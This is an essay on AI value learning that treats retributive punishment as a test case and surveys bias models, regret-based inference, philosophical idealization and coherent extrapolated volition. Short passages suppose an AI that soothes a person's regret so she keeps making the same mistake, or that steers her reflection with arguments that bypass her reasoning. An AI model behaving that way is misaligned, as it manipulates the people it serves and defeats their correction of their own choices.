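A learner can use a bias model, which describes the systematic mistakes people typically make, instead of assuming they make none. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss an example by Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, whose simulated people walk around a town with vegetarian cafés, noodle shops and donut stores. Some are noisily rational. Others are inconsistent over time, so they may plan to eat something healthier but give in when they pass a donut store, and they may or may not foresee this. Each of these three types may also be unsure which places are open, which makes six planners in all. The learner infers a person's tastes and planner together, and does so fairly well.

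Armstrong and Mindermann don't find this surprising, since the learner had only six planners to choose from and none of them was perverse. Even so, the learner could sometimes conclude only that either the person's decisions were very noisy or she didn't foresee her own inconsistency. Decisions look noisy when a person likes all the restaurants about equally, so such a conclusion relates her tastes to her planner without determining either. Our table likewise pairs each value of s with its own q without determining either.

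To use the table, the learner could estimate q from a habit that has nothing to do with punishment. Suppose the victim can pay 1 unit to service a machine, and servicing is normally worth 2.5 units to her because breakdowns are costly. On the last day before a machine is scrapped, servicing it achieves nothing. She pays 82% of the time on ordinary days and 38% of the time on the last day, which correspond to estimated net gains of 1.5 and −0.5. Someone who adjusted fully would estimate a net gain of −1 on the last day and pay 27% of the time. The victim's estimate fell by 2 when it should have fallen by 2.5, so her q is 0.8.

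If the same q applies when she punishes, b is 1.25 and s is 0.75. She then gets real satisfaction from punishment, though a quarter less than we would infer by assuming noisy rationality. This estimate depends on an assumption about what she wants, namely that she doesn't enjoy servicing machines. Few people would dispute that, but her choices alone can't confirm it.

The assumption that q carries over from machines to people is harder to defend. Jordan and Rand found a stronger effect of their reputational rule of thumb among people who deliberate less, which suggests that relying on such rules is partly a personal trait and might show up in several areas of someone's life. But somebody who has just been cheated is usually angrier than somebody with an old machine. If anger keeps her from checking what punishment will achieve, her q may be 0.8 for machines and only 0.5 for offenders. The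 learner would then credit her with 0.75 units of satisfaction when she has none.

The error could also go the other way, since a person may service machines without thinking but consider carefully before she hurts anyone. To account for this uncertainty, a learner could use a range for q instead of a single number. If q is between 0.6 and 1, s is between 0.33 and 1. That rules out a pure wish to deter, but the AI can't determine from it what to do at a price of 0.4.

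Another problem is that a bias model is least reliable for the people who most resemble H, because their q is low and the learner has to divide by q. Sampling error or a misremembered incident might change the measured gap between a victim's open and hidden net gains by 0.1. This changes the estimate of b by about 0.13 if q is 0.8, but by a whole unit if q is 0.1. If q is 0, the method can't estimate b, because a victim who doesn't adjust at all punishes at the same rate in both settings whatever her motive.

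### Learning the planner from people with known rewards

A bias model still requires somebody to specify the form of the bias. A learned planner instead uses a flexible statistical model, such as a neural network, to find the pattern. Researchers train the model to predict people's choices from their rewards, using people whose rewards they already know. For people whose rewards they don't know, they then use the trained model to find the rewards that best explain those people's choices. This method could reveal that people adjust less when they are in a hurry, or more after a recent mistake, even if nobody had thought of this beforehand.

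Experimenters can know people's rewards fairly well if they set those rewards themselves. In the delivery game that Knox and colleagues used, the rules fixed the rewards, and most players presumably had no strong feelings about the simulated sheep. The same applies to the machine example.

Punishment is different, because experimenters can decide what a participant earns by punishing but not how she feels about the offender. If they pay her 1 unit to let him go and she punishes him anyway, they don't know whether she made a mistake or valued his suffering at more than 1 unit. To train the model on punishment, they would need to know each participant's s, which is what they hoped to learn from the model.

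One way around this would be to have participants advise a client who, according to the instructions, wants only to prevent further theft and doesn't care whether thieves suffer. If a participant still recommends punishing a thief who will never find out, the advice is a mistake by the client's standard. Researchers could measure how often this happens and estimate q in a setting that involves a real wrong. But the participant's own wish for retribution might influence the advice. The researchers would then count that wish as a mistake and underestimate q, and a learner that used their estimate would miss some of the retribution in other people too. The researchers could also overestimate q, since people may think more carefully about a client's money than about their own grievances.

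### How she treats other people

Not every wish to harm is a wish for retribution. Some people simply like seeing others do badly, and a person may also harm others because she enjoys something that happens to get in their way. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, study how a learner can tell what a person wants for herself from how she feels about other people's welfare. In their model, her total reward is

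her own reward + λ × the average reward of the others in her group.

The weight λ is 0 if she is indifferent to the others, positive if she is altruistic and negative if she is spiteful. If λ is −1, she values a loss to the others as much as an equal gain for herself.

Suppose a cook keeps standing in front of the stove. Her colleague loses 4 units because of it, and we can infer from her choices that she gains 2. She may like the warmth, in which case her own reward is 2 and λ is 0. Or she may enjoy only her colleague's loss, in which case her own reward is 0 and λ is −0.5. Suppose she then works with someone who seldom needs the stove and loses only 1 unit. If she likes the warmth, she still gains 2 and stands there 88% of the time. If she is spiteful, she gains only 0.5 and stands there 62% of the time.

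Villin and Dimitrakakis prove a general version of this. When the learner sees only one group, potential shaping leaves everyone's own rewards ambiguous, even if the learner already knows each person's λ. But if each person appears in two groups whose other members change the consequences of her actions in sufficiently different ways, a learner with unlimited observations can determine every λ exactly and everyone's own rewards up to a constant. In one group, the learner can miss an error in a person's λ because some adjustment to her own or the others' rewards makes up for it. In another group, the same adjustment would lead to wrong predictions of behavior. Three people working in pairs can be enough, since each person appears in two of the three possible pairs.

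In a test, three simulated chefs worked in pairs in a small kitchen. Each was indifferent or mildly spiteful toward the others, with λ between −0.25 and 0. On a scale where random guessing has an error of 1, the method's error in estimating λ was 0.008 when it used episodes from all three pairs and 0.076 when it used the same number from a single pair. In randomly generated games with three players at a time, the corresponding errors were 0.024 and 0.35.

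The researchers also used the inferred rewards to build artificial partners with any chosen degree of altruism. Partners based on observations of all three pairs helped the chefs about as much as partners given the chefs' true rewards. Other partners were based on a competing method that used observations of only one pair, and making them more altruistic didn't help the chefs and sometimes harmed them. That method didn't separate the chefs' own wishes from their feelings about each other, so the altruistic partners pursued the wrong goals.

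A learner would need a richer model to apply this to punishment, because λ is the same toward everyone. A retributive person may wish most people well and want only wrongdoers to suffer. If her weight is 0.2 toward nine colleagues and −1 toward a tenth who stole from her, the average is 0.08, and a learner that fitted a single weight could conclude that she hardly cares about anyone. The model would need at least two weights for her, one for people who have wronged someone and one for people who haven't. The learner would have to observe her with both kinds of people, and preferably with the same person before and after the offense. Villin and Dimitrakakis suggest extending their work by making altruism depend on what people have done.

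The learner would also need to see cases where the victim could harm the offender without his finding out, as in the hidden games of Crockett and colleagues. Otherwise it could mistake punishment meant to deter for ill will. It would also have to estimate how much the victim thought the offender lost. The theorem assumes that people know each other's rewards, but a victim may greatly overestimate how much a fine hurts a rich man.

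Even with all this, the method would depend on an assumption about the planner. The theorem applies to people who are noisily rational and anticipate each other's behavior. The practical method assumes only that people usually come close to the best response, although Villin and Dimitrakakis say it is unclear whether their measure of closeness captures human irrationality. H would harm offenders in every group she joined, whether or not it deterred them, so the learner would give her a negative weight toward wrongdoers.

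### How much she will pay

People often judge how deep a motive goes by what someone will give up for it. *Doing the right thing for the right reason* (Mao, Reinecke and colleagues, 2023) turns this into a test. Its example is a man who volunteers for a charity, perhaps because he cares about its work or to impress a date. He might lie about his motive or not know it, so instead of asking him, we could send the date to work somewhere else, or make the shifts longer, and see whether he keeps coming.

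The researchers tried a version of the test on artificial agents trained with reinforcement learning. A tall agent could pick fruit from trees and shrubs and eat all of it. A short agent could digest only yellow fruit and couldn't reach the trees. When the short agent tried to pick a yellow fruit and failed, the tall agent could pick it and put it down for the short agent to eat. The researchers then separated the yellow fruit from the red with a desert. The wider the desert, the more eating time the tall agent lost by crossing it to help.

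They trained three tall agents, each with a different reward penalty for getting too far ahead of the short one. The agent with the largest penalty kept helping most as the desert grew, and the agent with the smallest stopped as soon as helping had a downside.

Mao and colleagues point out that an agent may persist only because it is inflexible about everything. They would therefore call one agent more moral than another only if it also responded to how much it had to give up when the behavior was morally neutral. They didn't test this, and they draw no conclusion about their agents' morality. They doubt that the agents would have acted differently if the short agent had been removed.

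Another difficulty with using cost to identify a motive is that a strong instrumental motive can persist at higher costs than a weak terminal one. The three tall agents all had the same kind of motive and differed only in its strength, so the experiment shows that agents with stronger motives persist at higher costs. If another offense would cost D 100 units instead of 10, punishing openly is worth 20 to her, and she will do it more often than not whenever it costs less than 20. R does so only up to a cost of 2. A learner that took persistence as a sign of retribution would therefore mistake D's motive for a terminal one and R's for an instrumental one.

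Secrecy removes this problem for D, who then has nothing to gain at any price, but it doesn't help with partial habits. In every row of our table, the victim values secret punishment at 1 unit before its price, because s + b(1 − q) is always 1. Unless a higher price makes her stop and think, her punishment falls in the same way in every row as the price rises, so the learner can't infer anything about q from her response to prices, however precisely it is measured.

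Mao and colleagues' second requirement is still useful because it can rule out one false positive. If a victim keeps paying for pointless punishment but soon stops paying to service a machine that is about to be scrapped, she isn't inflexible in general. She may want retribution, or she may have a habit that applies only to wrongdoers. Wealth can also produce a false positive, because a rich victim may keep punishing at prices that would stop a poor one who wants to punish just as much.

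### What she feels and says afterward

A victim's brain activity while she decides to punish in secret wouldn't reveal q either, because a response that tracked expected value would be equally strong in every row of the table. Her brain's response after the punishment, when she sees the offender's loss, might be more informative. We might expect it to be weak if she gets no satisfaction from the loss itself. But someone who has long associated punishing with safety may feel relief at having punished, and researchers would have to decide whether that relief is part of what she wanted or a side effect of her habit.

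People also judge their own behavior, and a learner could use those judgments. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a contestant who misspells a word in a spelling bee, calls himself an idiot, blushes and looks at his feet. His behavior alone doesn't show that he made a mistake, since he may have wanted to lose and then look ashamed. A learner could interpret his reaction by assuming that shame and regret are signs of a mistake.

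Such a premise is a normative assumption. In a blog post, *Normative assumptions*, Armstrong describes two equivalent ways to build one in. A learner can give some explanations a higher probability from the start, or it can revise the probabilities by an extra amount when it observes regret. For our victim, suppose the explanations in which q is 0.5 and q is 1 start out equally likely. Suppose also that she will regret a secret punishment 60% of the time if it was a mistake and 20% if it gave her the satisfaction she wanted. If she then regrets it, the odds become 3 to 1 that it was a mistake, or 75%. The calculation is ordinary probability theory, but the 60% and 20% are our assumptions, and we can't check them without already knowing which of her punishments were mistakes.

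The post tests the assumption about regret on a simple case. Someone receives either a sword or an iPhone at random, and says he is happy if he gets the sword and unhappy if he gets the phone. Without further assumptions, we learn only what he likes to say in each situation. If we take his regret at face value, we can conclude he prefers the sword. But the assumption doesn't rule out a completely irrational planner. He could want the sword, also want to lie about it, and be so bad at carrying out his plans that he tells the truth.

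To exclude that possibility, Armstrong lets the person influence which gift he gets. If he tries to get the sword and later says he wanted it, his words and actions agree. He might still be rational in one and perverse in the other, but that explanation is more complicated because it requires two planners instead of one. Repeating the experiment with different gifts would make the simpler explanation more and more likely. The learner couldn't identify a motive from simplicity alone, but simplicity becomes useful when combined with an assumption.

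This works only if regret means the same thing every time. Someone may hide his disappointment when a beloved but formal relative gives him a present. The post concedes that once the meaning of regret depends on context, simplicity again helps much less, because the learner needs a complicated account of when to believe people. One reader of the post adds that regret carries no information when a person regrets every choice. Our victim may be a mild case. Two independent expressions of regret would raise the odds from 3:1 to 9:1, but hers aren't independent if she apologizes for everything.

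The post proposes asking people when regret is genuine, both their own and other people's, and assuming that their answers to these more general questions are correct. A language model could ask many people such questions and sort the reasons they give for particular punishments. It has presumably learned from its training text much of what people ordinarily count as a motive or a mistake. Using that knowledge would save researchers from writing down every rule, but it would also build in the ordinary view of punishment, including where that view is biased or divided. Almost everyone agrees, for example, that it is a bias when an irrelevant number changes what people will pay, but people are likely to disagree much more about whether it is a mistake to punish somebody who will never know.

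Stated reasons also have false positives. A victim may say "he deserved it" because that is the most acceptable reason for something she did out of habit, or say "he has to learn" while hiding a wish for revenge from herself or from others. In Crockett and colleagues' experiment, for instance, the men's ratings of retribution were unrelated to their behavior.

Giving too much weight to regret would also give a learner a bad incentive. Armstrong and Mindermann warn against an AI that simply minimizes shame or regret. Such a system could reassure the victim after every secret punishment that she had done the right thing. This would remove her regret, which was evidence that she was making a mistake, but she would go on making it.

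What she regrets may be more informative than the fact that she regrets it. If she says that the punishment changed nothing, she sounds like H. If she is sorry that the offender never found out, she may be like M, who wants him to understand why he lost something. But she may also say that she enjoyed it and wishes she hadn't. She then regrets the desire itself, not a mistake in the planner's sense, because the punishment gave her exactly the satisfaction she was after. A learner that assumes regret signals an error would lower its estimate of s, although s describes her correctly.

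## Idealizing one person's desires

A victim who enjoys a secret punishment but wishes she didn't has a desire she would rather not have. An AI could describe that desire correctly and still not know whether to serve it. Many philosophers would say it should serve what she would want under better conditions, for example if she knew more or had thought longer. Replacing her present desires with the ones she would have under those conditions is called idealization.

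Idealization also seems to let an AI avoid having to identify the planner. R, who wants retribution, and H, who follows a deterrence heuristic, punish equally often in secret. If H would stop under better conditions but R would continue, an AI could predict what each would do under those conditions and act on the prediction.

*Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, an entry in the online AI alignment reference Arbital, describes Eliezer Yudkowsky's version of this idealization. Suppose a friend asks you for orange juice, but the refrigerator contains only lemonade. You bring the lemonade because you think he would ask for it if he knew there was no orange juice. Yudkowsky asks what a person would decide if they knew more, had more time to consider arguments, and understood themselves better, along with having somewhat more self-control. The entry presents the result as a theory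 of what is right from that person's perspective, and distinguishes it from the proposal to combine many people's extrapolated wishes.

One of Arbital's examples is a person who wants revenge on the Capulet family, but somebody could talk him out of it by explaining what revenge does to civilizations in the long run. This doesn't tell us his motive. He may have wanted revenge only to protect his family, or he may have wanted it for its own sake but decided that it would do too much harm. R gains 2 units from a punishment and loses 1 by carrying it out, so she will stop if she learns that she would lose another 3 in a feud. She still wants the offender punished, and she will do it if the danger of a feud passes.

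### Telling her everything

Richard Brandt proposed in 1979 that a desire is rational if it would survive repeated, vivid exposure to the relevant facts, a process he called cognitive psychotherapy. In the 1980s, Peter Railton tied a person's good to what she would want her actual self to want if she were fully informed and made no mistakes about means. Michael Smith asked in the 1990s what we would desire if we were fully rational, which for him includes having coherent desires.

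H needs to know that nobody will learn of the punishment. If she applies this fact, she will punish in secret no more often than D, who punishes only to deter. R will keep punishing as before, so full information seems to separate H from R.

But H may already know this fact. The men in Crockett and colleagues' experiment passed a quiz on the secrecy rule before they punished anyone in secret. H lacks the habit of using what she knows. Brandt's repetition might weaken H's rule, but it might also weaken R's desire. If R came to enjoy an offender's loss because safety usually followed it, repeated reminders that no safety follows could spoil the enjoyment. Brandt would then have to call R's desire irrational, although she wanted the punishment for its own sake. Railton's version avoids this problem by supposing that the idealized H makes no mistakes about means. But to apply it, we have to know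 already that secret punishment is a mistake about means for H and not for R.

Besides who will find out, full information includes things like the offender's childhood and what losing the money will be like for him. If R imagines his distress vividly enough, she may stop wanting him to lose it, even though she never had a false belief about deterrence.

Two critics of these theories doubt that a fully informed person is a suitable judge. David Sobel argued in 1994 that we can appreciate some ways of living only by living them, and that no single person can do this for all of them. A victim who has taken revenge, for example, can no longer find out what it is like to forgive without having taken revenge. Even if we made her forget each experience before the next and then restored all her memories at once, we would have little reason to trust her reaction to such a strange event. Connie Rosati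 argued in 1995 that taking in so much information would require a different imagination and character, and that the resulting person might have no authority over the original one. Someone who felt an offender's pain as vividly as her own would probably be gentler than the victim has ever been, so her mercy might not show what the victim wants.

Railton's theory partly meets this objection, because the informed self advises the actual one, as a friend might, instead of imposing her own tastes. Yet an adviser who no longer wants revenge may underrate how much it matters to someone who does. The objections matter less if we need to correct only the victim's belief about whether this punishment will prevent anything, because the victim can learn that without becoming a different person.

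### Asking which desires she wants to have

People have desires about their own desires. In 1971, Harry Frankfurt made such desires central to his account of what a person is. A smoker, for example, may want a cigarette and also want not to want it. An idealization could keep only the desires a person wants to have. It would drop R's wish for retribution if she is ashamed of it, and keep it if she isn't.

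A convinced retributivist passes this test easily. Isaac Wiegman's *The Evolution of Retribution* quotes the legal theorist Michael Moore on a nobleman in *The Brothers Karamazov* who has his dogs tear a boy apart in front of the boy's mother. Moore reports that he and most people he knows think the nobleman should be punished even if punishing him would do no good at all. Moore has examined such judgments for years and defends them in a book on criminal law, so an AI working for him couldn't dismiss his wish to punish as an impulse he would disown.

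H has no desire for the offender's suffering to endorse or reject. But she may want, with good reason, to remain someone who punishes without calculating. Her rule gains her 1 unit whenever punishment is open and loses her 1 whenever it is hidden, so always punishing is better for her than never punishing if more than half of her opportunities are open. An AI that took her endorsement of the rule at face value would keep punishing in secret. She would do better with an AI that punished only in the open, but the AI could work that out only if it knew why she wanted the rule.

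It is also unclear why a person's desires about their own desires should take priority over the desires themselves. Arbital concedes that adding self-control raises the question of which parts of the self should control the others. Wiegman cites the economist Robert Frank's observation that most cultures try to restrain revenge. Many people will therefore have learned to be ashamed of wanting revenge, and the procedure would discard that desire because of how they were raised. A man raised in a culture of honor may instead be ashamed of his reluctance to retaliate, and the procedure would discard that reluctance.

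Sometimes the AI can act without settling any of this. Suppose the victim asks a friend not to tell her where the offender lives. She may be an R who wants to be rid of her desire, or an H who has noticed that she punishes when it isn't worthwhile. Either way, she has asked for help not punishing.

### Making her judgments fit together

Nelson Goodman and John Rawls described a method in which no judgment is automatically final. We compare our verdicts on particular cases with our general principles and, when they conflict, revise either until they fit. Philosophers call the outcome reflective equilibrium.

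*Retributive Emotions and Retributive Intuitions* (Faul, 2025) describes the conflict that retribution creates. It compares two worlds with equal amounts of happiness and suffering. In the first, good people suffer and cruel people are happy, and in the second, the reverse is true. Faul finds it obvious that the second world is better, which seems to require that it matters who deserves what. But it is also plausible that answering suffering with more suffering only adds to the evil. H. L. A. Hart called retribution a kind of moral alchemy for this reason. Leo Zaibert tries to keep both thoughts by arguing that a whole can have a value its parts lack, as a symphony has value though its separate notes have none.

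The result therefore depends on which judgments a person refuses to give up. Wiegman writes about hell, which traditional doctrine describes as endless punishment. He argues that it can't reform or reconcile anybody, and that a very long but finite punishment would deter just as well. So if hell is just, punishment must have some value apart from its consequences. A believer who is certain that hell is just will accept this retributive principle. Wiegman doubts the principle and would rather revise the doctrine.

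Reflective equilibrium could even turn R and H into each other. Moore argues that only the retributive principle makes sense of the mass of our verdicts about wrongdoers. H's verdicts are the same as R's, since she too thinks that the offender who will never know should be punished. If she looks for the principle that best fits them, she will conclude that she believes in retribution, which is the mistake a value learner makes when it assumes that all her errors are random. R may be most attached to the principle that suffering has to do some good, in which case she will give up her verdicts and want only to deter.

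In science, we can learn how much weight to give simple principles by checking which theories predict correctly. We can't check a victim's equilibrium this way if her values are defined as whatever she arrives at.

The two worlds are still a useful test because, as with two completed histories, an H whose rule concerns only the future has no reason to prefer either. But she may prefer the second world because she imagines that people there have more reason to behave well.

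### Discarding a desire because of its origin

A desire's history might also count against it. Faul explains the general idea with a person who sees a flying saucer at 10 p.m., then remembers taking a pill that makes people see flying saucers at exactly that time. There might still be a saucer, but what he sees is no longer evidence of one.

Joshua Greene applied this reasoning in 2008 to moral judgments that don't depend on consequences, including retributive ones. He attributed these judgments to fast emotional reactions that evolved because they were useful, and he attributed judgments about costs and benefits to slower reasoning. Faul replies that people can think slowly about what an offender deserves and weigh it against the prospect of reforming him. Fast emotions can also contribute to judgments about consequences.

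Wiegman's argument is narrower. He agrees with Moore that our inclination to punish is the main evidence for the retributive principle. But if we have the inclination because punishing deterred our ancestors' enemies, he argues, we would have it whether or not the principle were true. He compares this to a demiurge tossing a coin to decide whether humans will be retributive. If the principle is true and we believe it, we are right by luck.

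Faul recounts another of Wiegman's examples, in which Geppetto builds Pinocchio as a cyborg whom other children will probably bully. Pinocchio may not always see the long-term benefit of standing up to bullies, so Geppetto makes him believe that doing so is worthwhile for its own sake. Once Pinocchio learns where this belief came from, he should no longer treat his conviction as evidence that it is true.

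That seems right about Pinocchio's belief, but an AI that serves him has to know what he wants. Geppetto's plan explains why Pinocchio wants to stand up to bullies, but he still wants to. As with anger, the function of a desire need not be the aim of the person who has it. R could accept all of Wiegman's argument, stop believing that punishment is good in itself, and still want the offender punished. If her desire depended on that belief, it might fade. But the AI would then be responding to a change in her, not to the fact that natural selection produced the desire. Arbital likewise denies that natural selection can justify anything.

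Debunking doesn't affect H, because her mistake is an estimate of what punishment prevents. Faul reports that Wiegman allows retributive intuitions a practical role because they often lead to decisions that are right on other grounds. On this view, we should use R's intuitions much as H uses her rule. That may be good advice for legislators, but it doesn't turn R's desire into a belief about deterrence.

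Faul mainly objects that Wiegman's argument rules out too much. Our ancestors probably also benefited from valuing their friends and loving their children, so by Wiegman's reasoning we can't rely on the intuition that friendship or parental love is valuable in itself. Faul concludes that Wiegman is pushed toward the view that everything valuable is valuable as a means. A value learner that applied Wiegman's reasoning consistently would remove one desire after another from the reward function until it reached the useless explanation that a person wants nothing and merely behaves.

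A defender could answer that retribution needs more justification than friendship because it hurts somebody. I think that is the best reason for treating them differently, but it is a moral reason for limiting what an AI does to offenders and has no bearing on whether the victim's desire is terminal.

Faul also disputes that retributive intuitions depend on anger, because his preference for the world in which the good are happy doesn't feel angry to him. Moore appeals to guilt as well as anger, by asking what we would think we deserved if we had done something terrible. But introspection can't settle where a calm judgment came from, and Wiegman cites some evidence that anger leads people to develop cooler retributive attitudes over time.

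The experimental evidence Faul reviews counts against the debunkers. In a 2022 study, Paul Rehren and Valerij Zisman told some participants to think carefully about their choices and gave others no such instruction. If retribution came from fast emotion, those told to think carefully should have shifted toward preventing future harm, but they didn't. H predicts a similar shift if careful thought would lead her to check her estimate. However, the instruction may not have made people think more carefully, which limits how much we can infer from the result.

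### The errors have to be found first

The lemonade example is easy because we already know that the friend wants a drink and is wrong only about the refrigerator. Most idealizations also remove biases, lapses and failures of self-control, which means keeping the reward function and replacing the planner with a better one. An AI can do this only if it can already distinguish the parts of the victim's mind that belong to the reward function from those that belong to the planner, which is the decomposition it was trying to learn.

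Suppose we correct the same record under four explanations, each of which has the victim punishing 73% of the time in both settings. Two are R and H, and the other two are R and H with the signs of both the wants and the planner reversed, as in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. Correction replaces each victim's planner with one that always takes the better option.

| Explanation of the record | Open punishment after correction | Hidden punishment after correction |
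|---|---|---|
| R | Always | Always |
| H | Always | Never |
| H reversed | Never | Always |
| R reversed | Never | Never |

The four corrected victims cover every possible combination. H reversed is the oddest, because she punishes only when doing so leaves her worse off and prevents nothing.

Nobody would take the reversed explanations seriously, because we assume people are usually fairly good at getting what they want. That assumption comes from us, not from the idealization, and it doesn't help distinguish R from H, because both are fairly competent.

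An AI could instead work from a list of recognized errors, but people disagree about whether secret punishment belongs on it. The common advice to consult one's calmer self isn't neutral either. Although anger may exaggerate an offense, a person may be calm because they have half forgotten it. If retributive wishes depended on anger, deferring to the calmer self would rule them out from the start.

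### Letting her do the reflecting

An AI could avoid dividing up the victim's mind by changing only how much information and time she has. It could tell her who will find out about the punishment, introduce her to people who took revenge and people who didn't, and give her a month to think. It would then ask what she wants and accept whatever she concludes as the answer.

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem doesn't rule out this approach, because a person's policy includes what she would say after such a month. An AI that knew the whole policy would know her answer even without knowing her reward function. But the approach replaces one normative assumption with another, namely that her conclusion should take precedence over what she wants now.

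H may conclude that punishing in secret was pointless. But she reflects with the same mind that follows the rule, and she may defend her habit by persuading herself that the offender deserved it. An outside observer might call this a rationalization, but the AI can't because it treats her conclusion as correct.

Her conclusion may also depend on the order of her experiences, even if she learns the same things in either order. Suppose she gets 0.5 units of satisfaction from punishing, less than the 1 unit she gives up to do it. Meeting the offender would halve that satisfaction, and hearing other victims speak would add 1 unit to it. If she meets the offender first, her satisfaction falls to 0.25 and then rises to 1.25, so she will want to punish him. If she hears the victims first, it rises to 1.5 and then falls to 0.75, so she won't.

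Whoever arranges the month can therefore influence the result, and that may be the AI. Arbital excludes arguments that hack a person's brain, such as moving patterns on a screen that would change anybody's mind about anything. It proposes using standards the person herself would endorse to distinguish valid arguments from things that merely change her mind. A film about grieving families is harder to exclude than the patterns, even if nearly everyone who sees it comes to favor harsher punishment, because it may contain nothing false and it works through its content. People who have seen it may say it helped them understand the issue, while people who haven't may call it propaganda.

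The victim could choose her own route, but if she is angry she may choose to hear only from people who share her anger. We might prefer the route she would choose if she were wiser, but we would already have to idealize her to know which route that is. Her approval of the route afterward isn't enough either, because converts usually approve of their conversion.

Arbital adds a safeguard against changing her by force. What is right by her standards depends on her present mind, so giving her a pill that makes her forgiving wouldn't make forgiveness right. This removes an AI's reason to drug her, but it doesn't settle which of the two orders in the example to use, because both start from her present mind.

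None of this matters much if nearly every reasonable way of idealizing a person's desires leads to the same conclusion. That seems fairly likely for H, because one simple fact is enough to correct her and she loses nothing she values by accepting it. R's case is less clear, because she may have to decide whether to let go of a grievance, and until she does, there may be no answer for an AI to predict.

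### When people's beliefs change

Experimenters can't give anyone full information, but they have tried to change one belief that retribution seems to depend on, which is that offenders could have acted otherwise. If an offender couldn't have, it is harder to argue that he deserves to suffer, though punishing him might still deter others.

Shariff, Greene and colleagues (2014), in *Free Will and Punishment*, first surveyed 244 Americans. Those who believed more strongly in free will gave retribution more weight as a reason for punishment (standardized coefficient 0.24), but they did not differ in their support for punishment based on its consequences (−0.02).

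In an experiment, 46 students read a passage by the biologist Francis Crick that either rejected free will or was about another subject. They then chose a prison sentence for a fictional man who had beaten somebody to death, from seven options ranging from no prison to life without parole. In the story, he would first undergo a nearly 100% effective treatment, both lawyers agreed he wouldn't offend again, and keeping him in prison afterward would deter nobody else. The average choice corresponded to about 10 years among students who read the neutral passage and about 5 among those who read the one rejecting free will (d = 0.82).

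In another experiment, 88 students read either two articles about neuroscience that never mentioned free will or two on unrelated topics. The neuroscience readers again chose shorter sentences (d = 0.45), and they also blamed the offender less. The difference in blame statistically accounted for much of the difference in sentences. A final study found less support for retribution among students who had taken a neuroscience course. (These are the figures as first published. The journal later issued a *Corrigendum*.)

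Even the students who had just read that free will is an illusion recommended about 5 years in prison for a man who posed no further danger. An H who believed the story would have chosen no prison. The students may have doubted that the treatment worked, or recommended the kind of sentence they thought killers usually get. The story ruled out only deterrence and preventing reoffending as reasons for prison, so they may also have hoped that prison would comfort the family or uphold the law. They also gave up nothing by choosing a prison sentence in a questionnaire.

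The effect of the passages is less certain than these numbers suggest. With about 23 students in each group, the first experiment could reliably detect only very large effects. *Free to be Healthy?*, a study of health behavior, notes that such manipulations usually shift belief in free will only slightly. In 2023, Oliver Genschow and colleagues pooled 145 experiments and found that the manipulations weaken the belief, but found no good evidence that they affect anything else. The correlation between belief in free will and punitiveness has held up better. *Free will belief predicts everyday punitiveness across 44 countries* finds that people who believe more in free will judge everyday wrongs more harshly, but notes that its data can't establish a cause. Wanting to punish may also give people a motive to believe in free will.

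If the effect is real, an argument talked some of the students out of retribution. They may still have wanted it for its own sake, because a terminal desire can have a condition. R wants wrongdoers punished because they deserve it. If she comes to think there is only an even chance that this man deserves it, punishing him is worth 1 unit to her instead of 2, and she will do it 50% of the time. If she becomes certain that he doesn't, the rate falls to 27%, though what she wants for its own sake hasn't changed. Similarly, a parent who learns that the child in a photograph isn't hers may lose interest in the photograph, though she never loved her child as a means to anything.

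It therefore matters which information changes a victim's mind. Learning that a punishment will deter nobody should stop H from punishing, but not R. Learning that the offender wasn't responsible should stop R. It may also stop H if blame triggers her rule, in which case both would behave like the students Shariff and colleagues studied.

We can learn more from how a victim treats an offender she doesn't blame but whom punishment would still deter, such as a small child. Punishing him gives her no retributive satisfaction, so her net gain is b − 1, where b is the value she gives to deterrence. This provides the extra equation we needed to find q, her adjustment to secrecy, which we couldn't find from her open and secret punishment of people she does blame. The victim who punished 73% of the time in the open and 50% in secret would punish a blameless offender 73% of the time if she only wanted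 to deter, and 50% of the time if she valued retribution and deterrence equally.

The calculation assumes that she is as willing to punish a blameless person for deterrence as a guilty one. Most people probably aren't, because they think it wrong to punish someone who isn't responsible. She would then punish blameless people less often, and a learner that ignored this reluctance would underestimate her wish to deter and infer a desire for retribution that she may not have.

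## Extrapolating the wishes of many people

An AI may learn how to serve a victim from her idealized wishes, but an AI powerful enough to affect everyone also has to consider the offender and all the people who would live with the results. Yudkowsky's (2004) proposal, coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), is that such an AI should do what humanity as a whole would want under better conditions.

In Yudkowsky's main example, which is similar to the one about lemonade in the refrigerator, Fred asks for box A because he guesses that it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so Yudkowsky says Fred's volition is to have box B. Under coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), an AI would model the mind of every living person, work out each person's volition in this way, and act where those volitions agree.

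| Clause | What it means |
|---|---|
| Knew more | We have the relevant facts, as Fred would if he knew what was in the boxes |
| Thought faster | We have more time to think and we reason better |
| Were more the people we wished we were | We have changed the parts of ourselves that we would like to change |
| Had grown up farther together | We have influenced each other for years instead of deciding alone |
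| Converges rather than diverges | Where our future wishes depend on choices we haven't made yet, the AI leaves our options open |
| Cohere rather than interfere | The AI acts on wishes that many people share and few people strongly oppose |
| Extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated | The AI counts only the desires and traits that we would want it to count |
| Interpreted as we wish that interpreted | The AI can rewrite or replace the whole procedure if we would want that |

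Yudkowsky adds some rough measures of how far to trust an extrapolation. Spread is unpredictability, as when there is a 30% chance that you will want a banana tomorrow. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when you would refuse a banana if you got one and complain if you didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain your volition to your present self. It is short if you would readily agree, medium if you would agree only after long education and argument, and long if you couldn't understand the explanation at all.

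A victim who follows a deterrence heuristic, like H, is a short distance from her volition if she would give up secret punishment as soon as somebody pointed out that it prevents nothing. A victim who wants retribution, like R, might give up that desire only after years of thought, which is at least a medium distance. If nobody could predict whether she would, her volition would also show spread.

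Coherence depends on how many people want something, how strongly they want it, and how clear their wishes are, so a strong and clear preference among 10% of people might block a weak and muddled one among 60%. Yudkowsky also wants the AI to need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. This would help offenders, because setting up a new system of punishment would take more agreement than preventing one. But later in the same paper he no longer insists that the first version of CEV include these rules, because he worries that people might never reach enough agreement to replace a poor starting procedure with a better one.

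He is firmer about what should happen if the extrapolation goes badly. If people's wishes are too chaotic, the AI must not guess, but should leave the question open and call a programmer, or shut itself down. Before the AI starts running permanently, the programmers may switch it off, but they may not steer it toward results they prefer. They might also appoint a Last Judge, a tolerant and broad-minded person who looks at the predicted outcome and answers only yes or no.

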